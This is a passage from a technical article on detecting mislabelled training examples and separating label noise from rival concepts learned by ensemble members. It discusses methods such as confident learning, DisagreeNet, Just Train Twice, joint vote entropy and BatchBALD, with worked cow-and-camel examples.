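Networks tend to learn the general pattern before they memorise exceptions, so a wrongly labelled example usually has a high loss early in training. Many filters rely on this. Co-teaching, for example, trains two networks side by side, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to learn from.

Another method, area under the margin, uses the scores that a network gives to the classes before it converts them to probabilities. If z_y is the score of the recorded class, then

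margin = z_y − (highest score of any other class).

The method averages the margin over all epochs and flags the examples with the lowest averages. If a network classifies a picture as a camel for most of its training but the recorded label is "cow", the average will probably be negative.

Confident learning estimates how often annotators confuse each pair of classes. It gets each picture's class probabilities from a network that did not train on that picture. It then sets a threshold for each class, which is the average probability of that class among the pictures labeled with it. If the threshold for "camel" is 0.9, a picture labeled "cow" with a camel probability of 0.93 counts as a probable camel. The method uses a table of these counts to estimate how many pictures in each class are mislabeled. One version then flags that many pictures in each class, starting with those whose recorded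 label has the lowest probability.

DisagreeNet, the filter that Shwartz and colleagues built on their finding about learning times, works as follows:

1. Train several networks on the same labels with different seeds, and compute each example's ensemble learning pace.
2. Fit two overlapping curves (beta distributions) to the learning paces of all the examples, one for the fast group and one for the slow group.
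3. Flag every example below the point where the curves cross. The share of flagged examples is the estimate of the noise rate.

Shwartz and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that the filter flags. With 20 per cent random mislabels in CIFAR-10, a filter using ten networks scored 0.94 and one using a single network scored 0.86. When each class could be mislabelled as only one other, the scores were 0.83 with ten networks and 0.55 with one.

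Real labelling mistakes were harder to find. DisagreeNet estimated that 17 per cent of the labels in Clothing1M were wrong, although other researchers estimated 38 per cent. Removing the examples DisagreeNet flagged raised test accuracy only from 69 to 70.8 per cent.

### Recent tests on realistic mistakes

In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) had each filter flag exactly as many examples as there were mislabels, then counted the mislabels it missed. The most reliable filter averaged a single network's probabilities over all epochs and computed the margin from the averages. The next table gives its results and the noise that would remain if a person corrected every flagged mislabel.

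| Dataset and type of mistake | Wrong labels before | Share of them missed | Wrong labels after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 20% | 7% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, each class mistaken for one other | 20% | 6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, three people's labels combined | 9% | 23% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, a wrong label wherever anyone gave one | 40% | 13% | 5.1% |
| Clothing1M, real | 38% | 28% | 10.9% |
| Food-101N, real | 19% | 35% | 6.5% |

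DisagreeNet's score for a single network came within two percentage points of this filter on all six. Confident learning did worse on the combined CIFAR-10N labels, where the four versions that used held-out predictions missed 30 to 52 per cent of the wrong labels.

Each filter flagged as many examples as there were mislabels, so it flagged one correct label for every mislabel it missed. On the combined CIFAR-10N labels, the best filter therefore flagged about 1,050 correct labels. These false alarms do no damage if a person checks every flagged example, as Pickler and colleagues assume, but they matter when a program deletes the flagged examples automatically.

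Other recent comparisons also found no filter that was best everywhere. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) tested filters on two sets of satellite images with several kinds and levels of noise. TopoFilter, which examines how examples cluster inside a network, had the best precision in 12 of 24 settings, and results varied more between the two datasets than between types or levels of noise. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) used 19 datasets labelled by simple rules, with errors concentrated where the rules conflict or don't apply. Calibrating the classifier improved detection, but the experiments included a validation set with clean labels.

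In *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026) trained a model to weight eight filters for a new dataset. On average, the combination did about as well as confident learning alone. To add noise, they changed the labels in which a simple classifier had least confidence, because annotators make more mistakes near class boundaries. But in a two-class task, the classifier has least confidence in the labels it already contradicts, so changing those labels makes them agree with it. This may help explain why the filters generally did worse at low noise rates. If the simple classifier sorted animals by background, this procedure would begin by relabelling cows on sand as camels, and a filter that relies on the background would not flag the new labels.

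### Counterexamples can look like mistakes

Suppose the source data contain 10,000 pictures, of which 9,900 show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. Annotators accidentally mislabelled 500 of those 9,900. The other 100 pictures show cows on sand with correct labels, which makes them counterexamples to the background concept. A classifier that sorts by animal contradicts 500 labels, and one that sorts by background contradicts 600.

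If a filter's network has learned the background, it may flag all 600 pictures. Of these, 83 per cent are mislabelled, and the filter misses no mislabels, so its F1 score is 0.91. That is good by the usual standards, but the effect on the search for rival concepts depends on what happens to the flagged pictures.

| Treatment of the 600 pictures | Labels the animal classifier contradicts | Labels the background classifier contradicts |
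|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 500 | 600 |
| Delete them | 0 | 0 |
| Let the filter's network relabel them | 100 | 0 |
| Have a person check them | 0 | 100 |

Before cleaning, the two classifiers disagreed on 100 pictures, and the labels matched the animal classifier on every one. Deleting the flagged pictures leaves 9,400 that all fit both concepts, so cleaning creates concept ambiguity. Automatic relabelling is worse, because it turns the cows on sand into evidence for the background concept. A person who checks the 600 flagged pictures can correct the mislabels and keep the counterexamples, but that takes far more labels than the sixteen that DivDis uses by default.

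Real filters may flag fewer counterexamples than this. The best evidence of how many comes from research on group robustness, which tries to make classifiers accurate even on rare combinations such as waterbirds on land. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained one network briefly and collected the training examples it got wrong, which are the ones a high-loss filter would delete. They then trained a second network on data that repeated those examples many times.

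The standard version of Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures, of which 56 show waterbirds on land and 184 show landbirds on water. The first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and, judging by the published rates, roughly 70 of the 184 landbirds on water. A filter that deleted every picture this network got wrong would remove about half of these counterexamples. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few men are blond, the first network misclassified 94.7 per cent of the blond men in the training set.

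### Group-robustness methods under label noise

Just Train Twice depends on high-loss examples being rare and correctly labelled. It raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background in Waterbirds from 72.6 to 86.7 per cent. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with random label errors.

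| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| END, Oh and colleagues' method | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |

With 20 per cent noise, Just Train Twice was right on only 13.5 per cent of all test pictures, so reversing its answers would have made it right on 86.5 per cent. A likely reason is that the wrong labels outweighed the correct ones when the second network was trained. There are four correct labels for every wrong one at that noise rate, so this happens if each wrong label has more than four times the weight of a correct one.

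END chooses examples by the entropy of a network's prediction instead of by its loss. Unlike the loss, the entropy does not depend on the recorded label, provided that the network has not memorised it. A clear picture of a cow on grass gets a confident prediction even if it is labelled "camel", while a picture of a cow on sand may get an uncertain one because the animal and the background point to different classes. For a simple linear model, Oh and colleagues prove that mislabels are more common among the high-loss examples than in the whole dataset, but not among the high-entropy examples.

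Blurred photographs also have high entropy, so END would give them extra weight. Oh and colleagues suggest that leaving out the aleatoric part of the uncertainty might improve the method. The theorem also assumes that no feature predicts the class almost perfectly. A network that relies entirely on a background cue will misclassify the cow on sand with high confidence, and therefore low entropy, so Oh and colleagues add a penalty for overconfidence.

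Methods that retrain only a network's last layer have the same weakness. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) tested one of them, SELF, in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. SELF retrains the last layer on the misclassified examples with the highest loss. With 10 per cent label noise, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.8 to 7.6 per cent. Stromberg and colleagues did not test another version of SELF, which selects examples on which two models disagree. If one model stops early and the other has fitted every label, I expect that version to select both mislabelled examples and counterexamples, because the first model's predictions differ from the given labels on both.

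Stromberg and colleagues replaced each label with the majority label among the most similar examples before running SELF, which restored SELF's accuracy to 89.6 per cent. However, they cleaned and retrained on a part of the data in which landbirds were as common on water as on land, so the test does not show whether a majority vote would wrongly relabel rare counterexamples. They also measured similarity with a network trained on clean labels. A related method, kNN-RAD, reached 86.9 per cent in their tests with 30 per cent noise. It reached only 68.9 per cent in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where the noise affected the whole training process.

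Noise-tolerant training methods may also protect common examples better than rare ones. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) split CIFAR-10 images into two groups, containing 70 and 30 per cent of the data. With these methods, calibration in the larger group held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but in the smaller group it worsened even at low noise rates.

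### Late and steady, or late and erratic?

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that loss stays high on minority examples but is erratic on mislabels. Its ensemble members give extra weight to high-loss examples during training. On CIFAR-10 with 10 and 20 per cent random mislabels, this worked better than giving extra weight to random examples. The paper attributes the result to the difference in loss, but the experiment compared overall performance and included no known counterexamples, so it supports that explanation only indirectly.

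Liu and colleagues' results cast some doubt on whether cleaning the labels first solves the problem. They studied a method that keeps updating its set of high-loss examples. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land that this set included rose and fell sharply during training, at times dropping to 20 per cent. Giving these pictures extra weight may have temporarily lowered their loss.

If counterexamples do have a steadily high loss, different networks should learn each one at about the same late epoch, whereas Shwartz and colleagues found that networks learn a given mislabel at different times. DisagreeNet averages across networks, which hides this difference. Suppose that training lasts 100 epochs. A cow on sand that all ten networks learn at epoch 60 has a learning pace of 0.4, and so does a mislabel that five networks learn at epoch 40 and five at epoch 80. The spread of learning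 times would separate the two, but neither paper tested it on counterexamples.

### Checking each label against two concepts

Ensemble members that have learned different concepts offer another way to separate mislabelled pictures from counterexamples. If one head classifies by the animal and another by the background, the label "camel" on a cow on grass contradicts both predictions, while the label "cow" on a cow on sand contradicts only the background head's prediction. A filter could therefore delete only the pictures whose labels contradict both predictions.

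| Picture and recorded label | Animal head | Background head | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, "cow" | Agrees | Agrees | Keep |
| Cow on grass, "camel" | Contradicts | Contradicts | Delete |
| Cow on sand, "cow" | Contradicts nothing | Contradicts | Keep |
| Cow on sand, "camel" | Contradicts | Agrees | Keep, although the label is wrong |

In the example with 10,000 pictures, suppose that each head independently departs from its own concept on 2 per cent of pictures. The rule then deletes about 480 of the 500 mislabels, 4 ordinary pictures with correct labels and 2 of the 100 pictures of cows on sand. The remaining pictures of cows on sand already have labels, so we can also use them to choose between the heads. No published experiment appears to have tested this rule, and it depends on several conditions.

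For the filter to work, the heads must have learned different concepts. In an ordinary ensemble, all ten members may rely on the background and contradict the "cow" label on every picture of a cow on sand. Adding more members of the same kind would only make the filter more confident in deleting those pictures.

The heads must also not have memorised the labels they are used to check. If both have fitted all 10,000 labels, their predictions match every label and the rule deletes nothing. To prevent this, an engineer could stop training early or use predictions for held-out pictures. Pickler and colleagues found that held-out predictions did not consistently improve other filters, so early stopping may be enough.

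Mislabels that fit one concept pass the test. If annotators accidentally label 5 of the 100 cows on sand as camels, those labels contradict only the animal head and look like evidence for the background. This does little harm, because the other 95 labels still support the animal concept. Noise that depends on the cue is more dangerous. If hurried annotators label 60 of the 100 cows as camels because they see sand, the labels support the background concept by 60 to 40, and comparing the labels with the heads cannot reveal that the majority is wrong.

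Jo and colleagues tested noise of this kind by changing labels only in the rare combinations. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the worst-group accuracy of kNN-RAD on Waterbirds fell from 88.1 to 7.5 per cent. Even at the highest rate, only about 144 labels were wrong, or 3 per cent of the training set, so the drop in accuracy would be hard to predict from an estimate of overall noise.

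Their method, POTER, still reached 78.3 per cent. It compares each training picture with correctly labelled reference pictures of the same recorded class, taken from the rare combinations of class and background. A waterbird on land resembles the reference waterbirds on land and gets a high weight, while a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird does not and gets a low one. However, someone has to know that the background is a misleading cue to assemble the reference set, and a user still looking for rival concepts would not yet know this.

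### Why no filter removes class overlap

When a blurred photograph could show either a camel or a cow, neither label is wrong. Suppose the source data contain 100 such photographs with η(x) = 0.6, of which annotators labelled 60 "camel" and 40 "cow". A filter that keeps only the more likely class deletes the 40 labelled "cow". A network trained on the rest will learn to predict "camel" with near certainty for such photographs, although the true probability is still 0.6.

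Filtering can even increase confident disagreement. If η(x) is 0.5 for blurred photographs and each ensemble member has its own filter, one filter may delete the "cow" labels and another the "camel" labels. The two members will then make confident, opposite predictions on new blurred photographs, as members with rival concepts do on a photograph of a cow in the desert.

Deleting every blurred photograph from the source data creates a different problem, because the source loss then no longer constrains the heads' predictions on such pictures. Heads trained to disagree can therefore contradict each other on them with little penalty. The target data will still contain blurred photographs, and because these filters compare predictions with recorded labels, which the target pictures lack, they cannot flag them.

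## Does the pattern of disagreement across inputs give rival concepts away?

Ensemble members that have learned rival concepts split the same way on many inputs. If half of them classify images by background, that same half calls every cow on sand a camel. Noise should split the members differently on each image, because a member that happens to call one blurred photograph a camel should be no more likely than the others to call the next one a camel. A user can look for this difference using only the votes, without the recorded labels that a filter needs.

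### Six evenly split pictures

Suppose a large ensemble splits evenly between "cow" and "camel" on each of six target pictures. Each member's six votes can form 2⁶ = 64 patterns. If the pictures show cows on sand, and half the members sort by background and half by animal, only two patterns occur, "cow" six times and "camel" six times. If the pictures are blurred and the votes are independent, all 64 patterns are equally common.

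The joint entropy of the votes measures this variety. If p(v) is the share of members whose six votes form pattern v, then

H(V₁, …, V₆) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

which is 1 bit for two equally common patterns and 6 bits for 64.

| | Cows on sand, two concepts | Blurred photographs, independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Split on each picture | Half and half | Half and half |
| Sum of the six single-picture entropies | 6 bits | 6 bits |
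| Joint entropy | 1 bit | 6 bits |
| Correlation between votes on any two pictures | 1 | 0 |
| Pictures still in dispute after one reliable label | 0 | 5 |

No score computed one picture at a time can tell these ensembles apart. If the members are confident, even the mutual information score is 1 bit for every picture in both columns. But suppose someone reliably labels one picture and the user drops the members that got it wrong. The remaining members agree on the other five pictures if there are two concepts, but are still evenly split on all five if the votes are independent.

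Real ensemble members don't follow their concepts perfectly. If each one departs from its concept on 5 per cent of pictures, the joint entropy rises to 2.7 bits and the correlation falls to 0.81, so the members are still far from independent.

### Measuring the pattern

The simplest measure is the correlation, across members, between the votes on one picture and the votes on another, with "camel" counted as +1 and "cow" as −1. A strong negative correlation is as informative as a strong positive one. Members that sort by background call a camel on grass a cow and a cow on sand a camel, while the other members label both correctly, so the correlation between these two pictures is −1. Squaring the correlations before averaging them keeps positive and negative values from cancelling out.

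Total correlation covers all the pictures at once. It is the sum of the single-picture entropies minus the joint entropy,

Σ H(Vᵢ) − H(V₁, …, Vₙ),

or 5 bits for the cows on sand and zero for the blurred photographs. It also works with probabilities in place of votes. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves that total correlation then equals the sum of the mutual information scores for the separate pictures minus the score for the whole set. Once the member is fixed, its labels for different pictures are independent, so the members' average entropies add up and cancel. A blurred photograph to which every member gives the same probability therefore contributes nothing.

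The paper also gives a cheaper calculation for pairs. For pictures x and x′, the ensemble's probability of the labels a and b is

p(a, b) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(a | x) · pₘ(b | x′),

and the mutual information between the two labels follows from it. The DivDis penalty has the same form but compares two heads across many pictures, while this compares two pictures across many members.

A user can also estimate how much one label would reduce disagreement elsewhere. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score for this, expected predictive information gain (EPIG). EPIG measures how much information a label for one input is expected to give about the model's predictions for other inputs. In the six-picture example, labelling a cow on sand gives 1 bit about each of the other five pictures, and labelling a blurred photograph gives none.

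None of these measures works on a single DivDis network with its default two heads. Whenever two heads disagree on a picture, they split one against one, whatever the cause, so the correlation is always 1 or −1. The user has to train DivDis several times and compare the runs. Two opposed heads can divide six pictures in 32 ways, so if the disagreement is independent noise, a second run whose heads disagree on the same six pictures has only a 1 in 32 chance of dividing them the same way as the first.

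### Why active learning uses joint predictions

BALD, a common active learning method, requests labels for the inputs with the highest mutual information scores. If a program requests ten labels at a time, the ten highest-scoring inputs may be near copies of each other. Researchers developed joint scores to avoid requesting labels that provide the same information.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replaced the sum of the single scores with one score for the whole batch,

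H(y₁, …, yₙ) − (1/M) Σₘ Σᵢ H(yᵢ | member m).

Finding the best batch would take too long, so the program adds one input at a time, always the one that raises the score most. Kirsch and colleagues prove that the resulting batch scores at least 63 per cent as high as the best one. They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On a version with three slightly different copies of every digit, choosing by summed scores did worse than choosing at random, while BatchBALD still worked well. On the ordinary version, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 250 for summed scores. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025), which chooses batches within a budget, builds on the same joint score and treats it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

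BatchBALD can favour noisy inputs over those that would reveal rival concepts. It scores six cows on sand at 1 bit as a batch, but six blurred photographs at 6 bits if the members have memorised noise and vote confidently and independently. After requesting a label for one cow on sand, it would therefore fill the rest of its batch with blurred photographs. Well-calibrated members would prevent this, because they would all give the blurred photographs similar probabilities. EPIG is more suitable for finding rival concepts, since it favours labels that affect many other predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that EPIG led to more accurate models than BALD across a range of datasets, but neither BatchBALD nor EPIG appears to have a published test on rival concepts.

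In the BatchBALD experiments, Kirsch and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout instead of separate networks, and kept the same parts of the network switched off for every input in a pass. If those parts changed between inputs, each vote in a pass would come from a different "member", and a real split between concepts would look like independent noise.

### The argument against single-input scores

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether methods that predict single labels equally well are also equally good at predicting several labels jointly. The researchers generated two-class tasks from random networks and scored each method by how far its predictions were from those of someone who knew the network that produced the labels, so lower scores are better. For single inputs, an ordinary network scored 0.129 and an ensemble 0.128. For ten inputs at once, they scored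 1.367 and 1.356, so the ensemble hardly helped.

The joint score fell to 1.015 when each member also had a prior function, a fixed random network whose output is added to the member's own. Training can correct for this addition where there are data, but elsewhere the random differences between members remain. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) found that on real datasets, too, methods that were equally good on single inputs differed greatly on joint predictions. These results cast doubt on whether an ordinary ensemble's joint votes reflect everything that the source data leave open. But they concern uncertainty in general, and a prior function may add random variety without producing a member that sorts by animal.

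Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando also call for a joint distribution in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, but they mean that of an input and its label. They gave five networks trained on CIFAR-10 a test set in which a fifth of the pictures were photographs of house numbers. Mutual information was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the familiar pictures. They conclude that a system should also estimate how likely the input is, given the training data. Such an estimate might flag a cow in a desert as unusual, but it might also flag a calf or a badly blurred photograph. It would not show whether the members' votes on different pictures are correlated.

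Their paper gives a limit that also applies to joint votes. Disagreement among M members can add at most log M to the entropy of a prediction, because it can reveal no more than which member made the prediction.

### Too few members

This limit matters because ensembles are usually small. Eight members can produce at most eight patterns, so their joint entropy is at most 3 bits. If they split evenly on each of six pictures, the single-picture entropies add up to 6 bits, so the total correlation is at least 3 bits even if the votes are unrelated. With 64 members and independent votes, the estimated joint entropy averages about 5.2 bits instead of 6. Getting within 0.05 bits of the true value takes around a thousand members.

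*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) notes that practical ensembles often have ten members or fewer because larger ones take too much compute. It proposes the epinet, a small network whose inputs are a large network's features and a random number. Each value of the number acts as another ensemble member. On ImageNet, the epinet gave better joint predictions than 100 separate networks, with fewer parameters than two of them. It is uncertain whether the epinet is suitable for finding rival concepts, because a large network that has learned only the background may provide few features of the animal.

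Pairwise correlations need fewer members, provided that there are many pictures. With eight members, the correlation between two unrelated pictures is typically about 0.38, positive or negative. The average squared correlation across all such pairs is 1/7, or 0.14, whereas it would be 1 if each member strictly followed one of two concepts. The user can find the chance level for any ensemble by shuffling the votes among the members separately for each picture, which keeps each picture's split the same but removes any link between pictures.

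### How independent is ordinary noise?

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) provides the best evidence that ordinary disagreement is independent across inputs. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seeds. Of these, 36.2 per cent classified one test picture correctly and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 22.0 per cent of the networks would get both right, and 21.8 per cent did. Only five pairs of pictures in the test set departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

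Jordan also split the test set in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other. If some networks had sorted by animal and others by background, and the test set had contained enough mismatched pictures, whichever of these two groups was more accurate on one half would also have been more accurate on the other.

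His formula for the differences that carry over to new pictures is

(n/(n − 1)) · [ Var(error rate) − (1/n²) Σ Var(errorᵢ) ],

where n is the number of test pictures and each variance is over training runs. The subtracted term is the variance that independent errors would produce, so the result is the average covariance between errors on different pictures. For the six evenly split pictures, it is 0.25 with two concepts and zero with independent votes. Unlike the measures based on votes, it requires correct labels.

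Shared differences can also have causes other than rival concepts. When Jordan trained networks for 4 epochs instead of 64, some were better than others on everything, and the standard deviation of their true error rates was 0.52 percentage points rather than 0.033. When he fine-tuned a large version of the language model BERT, training was so unstable that the standard deviation reached 2.08 points. A few failed runs that make the same mistakes can therefore look like a group that learned a rival concept. Removing members with poor source accuracy would exclude most failed runs.

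The shared differences were also larger on different target data. Jordan tested 1,000 ImageNet-trained networks on three collections of unfamiliar kinds of image. The shared variance was at least six times as high as on a new set of ordinary images, and he could not identify why. Rival concepts are one possible cause, but the differences were small, with a standard deviation of 0.257 percentage points on sketches. The standard deviation would be 25 points if half the members sorted by animal and half by background, and half the target pictures were mismatched.

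Seeds can also affect a general property of a network, such as its robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often software could prove that small changes to an input would not alter a network's answer. The correlation between seeds' results on two test sets was at least 0.966 for handwritten digits but as low as 0.311 for a dataset called Mars Frost. Differences between members that recur on new inputs are therefore weak evidence of rival concepts unless they also show which inputs the concepts would classify differently.

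### Networks that learned different rules

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* provides the most direct evidence that rival concepts produce shared splits. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string labelled "true" had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested. Every string labelled "false" had neither property, so a network could learn either to count brackets or to check nesting. The target strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were badly nested, so counting gives "true" for all of them and checking nesting gives "false".

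All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out source data. On 1,000 target strings, most networks fell into two groups that matched the two rules. A smaller third group answered "true" whenever the first bracket was an opening one. Joint votes would show this structure clearly, because three strictly followed rules produce at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of joint entropy over any number of strings.

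The third group also shows that a consistent split can come from a rule that nobody would seriously propose as the meaning of the labels. Its rule gets half of the "false" training strings wrong, so it is not a rival concept that fits the source labels. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

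In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found similar groups in a more realistic setting. They compared copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on natural language inference, with only the seed differing between copies. On specially written pairs of test sentences, one group relied on which words the two sentences shared, while a larger group was sensitive to sentence structure.

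These groups could be found without the special sentences. Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary data. The loss stayed low when the two models came from the same group but rose for intermediate mixtures when they came from different groups. Researchers could use this method to look for rival concepts with source data alone, although it may work only for certain networks. Earlier research on images had found no such rise between models fine-tuned from one pretrained network, but had found one even between similar models trained from scratch.

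A member's group can also depend on when training stops. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) compared training runs in which a model could follow either a rule based on word order or one based on sentence structure. Some runs settled on one rule, while others kept switching between the two even though their accuracy on familiar data remained stable. Comparing several saved versions of each member would show whether its votes have settled.

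### Replicating and explaining a split

One further test these studies suggest is to train a new ensemble with new seeds and, if possible, a new sample of source data. The pictures whose votes went together in the old ensemble should also go together in the new one. Another even vote on a particular picture is not enough, since a blurred photograph may divide every new ensemble evenly. A new source sample helps to rule out memorised labels. If one mislabelled picture of a cow made members split on ten similar target pictures, the split should disappear when that picture is no longer in the sample.

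The other test is to look for a feature that people can name and that predicts how each group votes. Blur might predict which pictures the members disagree on, but the presence of sand also predicts which members will say "camel". Lee and colleagues ran checks of this kind. In a toy task with three input features, they correlated each feature with each model's predictions. The DivDis heads relied on different features, while separately trained models all used a roughly equal mix. In pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a vehicle, they mapped the regions that influenced each head and found that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

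With few pictures, a feature can easily match the votes by chance. A random yes-or-no feature has a 1 in 32 chance of dividing six pictures the same way the votes do. Someone who tries 100 such features has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one match. With 20 pictures, that chance falls to about 0.02 per cent.

A feature that predicts a group's votes may also not be what its members use to decide. Li and colleagues found that networks with a component that tracked nesting usually followed the nesting rule on target strings. But disabling the most common type of this component made the networks follow the rule more closely, so it had been reducing their use of the rule.

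Both tests have been tried on tasks with known rival concepts, but not with noisy labels added. They also fail if no member has learned the rival concept. In Li and colleagues' experiment, no single-layer network learned to check nesting, and all those trained with a penalty on large weights learned to count. An ensemble of these penalised networks would answer "true" to every target string, and adding members trained from new seeds would not change that. Lee and colleagues saw the effect on Waterbirds, where using target labels to choose the better of two ordinary ensemble members raised worst-group accuracy only from the ensemble's 34.8 per cent to 36.0 per cent.

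### How much disagreement would noise cause alone?

The votes on different pictures may be related even when noise is the only cause. If sampling error shifts a member's boundary slightly towards cows, that member may label several similar borderline cows as camels. To judge whether a split is unusual, a user needs to know what splits noise alone would produce.

Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, come closest to such a baseline. They studied how much a prediction about a patient depends on which training labels are wrong. They start by assuming a noise model, which gives the probability that each recorded label is wrong. For example, suppose 10 per cent of patients have a disease and the records miss a tenth of these cases. A patient recorded as healthy then has the disease with probability 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1 per cent.

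The program randomly flips labels at these rates to produce one plausible version of the correct labels. By default, it discards versions in which the share of flips is more than 10 per cent above or below the expected rate. It then trains a new model on the flipped labels and repeats the process m times. The disagreement on input x is the share of new models that contradict the original model f:

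(1/m) Σₖ 1[fₖ(x) ≠ f(x)].

Nagaraj and colleagues also define "ambiguity", the share of new models that contradict the flipped or unflipped label used to train them. Ambiguity requires a recorded label, which target pictures lack, so only the disagreement score can be computed for them.

They tested the method on five sets of clinical records, treating the original labels as correct and flipping 5, 20 or 40 per cent of the positive ones. A training method that allows for noise improved average accuracy but did not show which predictions to trust. In records used to predict death, with 40 per cent of positives flipped, it cut the error of a simple linear classifier from 33.2 to 19.4 per cent. But for 19.5 per cent of the patients, comparing the prediction with the recorded label still led to the wrong conclusion about whether the prediction was right.

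Ambiguity helped to find such cases. On one set of records about shock, dropping the most ambiguous fifth of the training examples reduced test error by 14.9 per cent compared with choosing examples by the model's own confidence. Nagaraj and colleagues tested the disagreement score on 992 laboratory experiments on gene regulation, taking the noise rates from the experiments' p-values. Skipping the fifth with the most disagreement raised the success rate of the rest by 10.7 per cent compared with choosing by confidence.

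These results show that retraining on plausible labels can identify predictions that are sensitive to noise. Nobody appears to have used the method to separate noise from rival concepts. A user could do this by comparing the ensemble's disagreement on each target picture with the disagreement among the retrained models. Disagreement should be high in both for a blurred photograph, but only in the original ensemble for a cow in a desert. The user would also need to compare the correlations between pictures, since noise can produce some of those too.

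The retrained models could learn rival concepts, because the flipped labels still fit the animal and the background about equally well. If some models then sorted by animal and others by background, the baseline would include the disagreement it was meant to exclude. This would be less likely if every model started from the same weights, was trained on the examples in the same order and got no reward for disagreement. But the baseline would then leave out any extra noise-driven disagreement that the reward causes, so a large gap would still not prove that there is a rival concept.

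Random corrections also add noise. If one label in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, flipping a random tenth of the labels corrects a tenth of the mistakes but spoils a tenth of the correct labels, so the share of wrong labels rises from 10 to 18 per cent. Adding fresh noise to the recorded labels has the same effect. The baseline may therefore overstate how much disagreement the original noise caused, and a user could dismiss a real rival concept.

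### Systematic mislabelling

The most serious problem is noise that follows a pattern. Suppose that one annotator labelled every calf as a camel while the others labelled calves correctly. If some members learn that calves are camels and others that they are cows, they will split the same way on every calf. The split will recur with new seeds, and the feature behind it has an obvious name, "calf". The disagreement would therefore pass every vote-based test for rival concepts, even though label noise caused it.

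Nagaraj and colleagues' noise models include errors that are more common in some groups than in others, such as diagnoses affected by racial bias. A baseline with this kind of noise could reproduce the split on calves, but only if the user already suspected calves were the problem. A baseline that spread the same number of mistakes evenly over the pictures would produce much less disagreement on calves, so the user would conclude there was a rival concept.

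| Cause of the disagreement | Do votes on different pictures go together? | Does the grouping recur with new seeds? | Does it recur with newly labelled source data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival concepts, some members with each | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent noise on blurred photographs | No | No | No |
| One memorised mislabel, several similar target pictures | Yes | Often | No |
| One annotator's rule about calves | Yes | Yes | Only if the new annotators share the rule |
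| A few failed training runs | Yes | Only if runs fail in the same way | Only if runs fail in the same way |

*Expected results with enough members to measure the votes reliably.*

Mistaking the annotator's rule for a rival concept may do little harm. The user would ask a person about a calf, and one correct answer would show how to label the other calves too, just as one label does for the cows on sand. But the annotator who made the mistake will repeat it if asked, so the user should consult the labelling guidelines or the people who wrote them.
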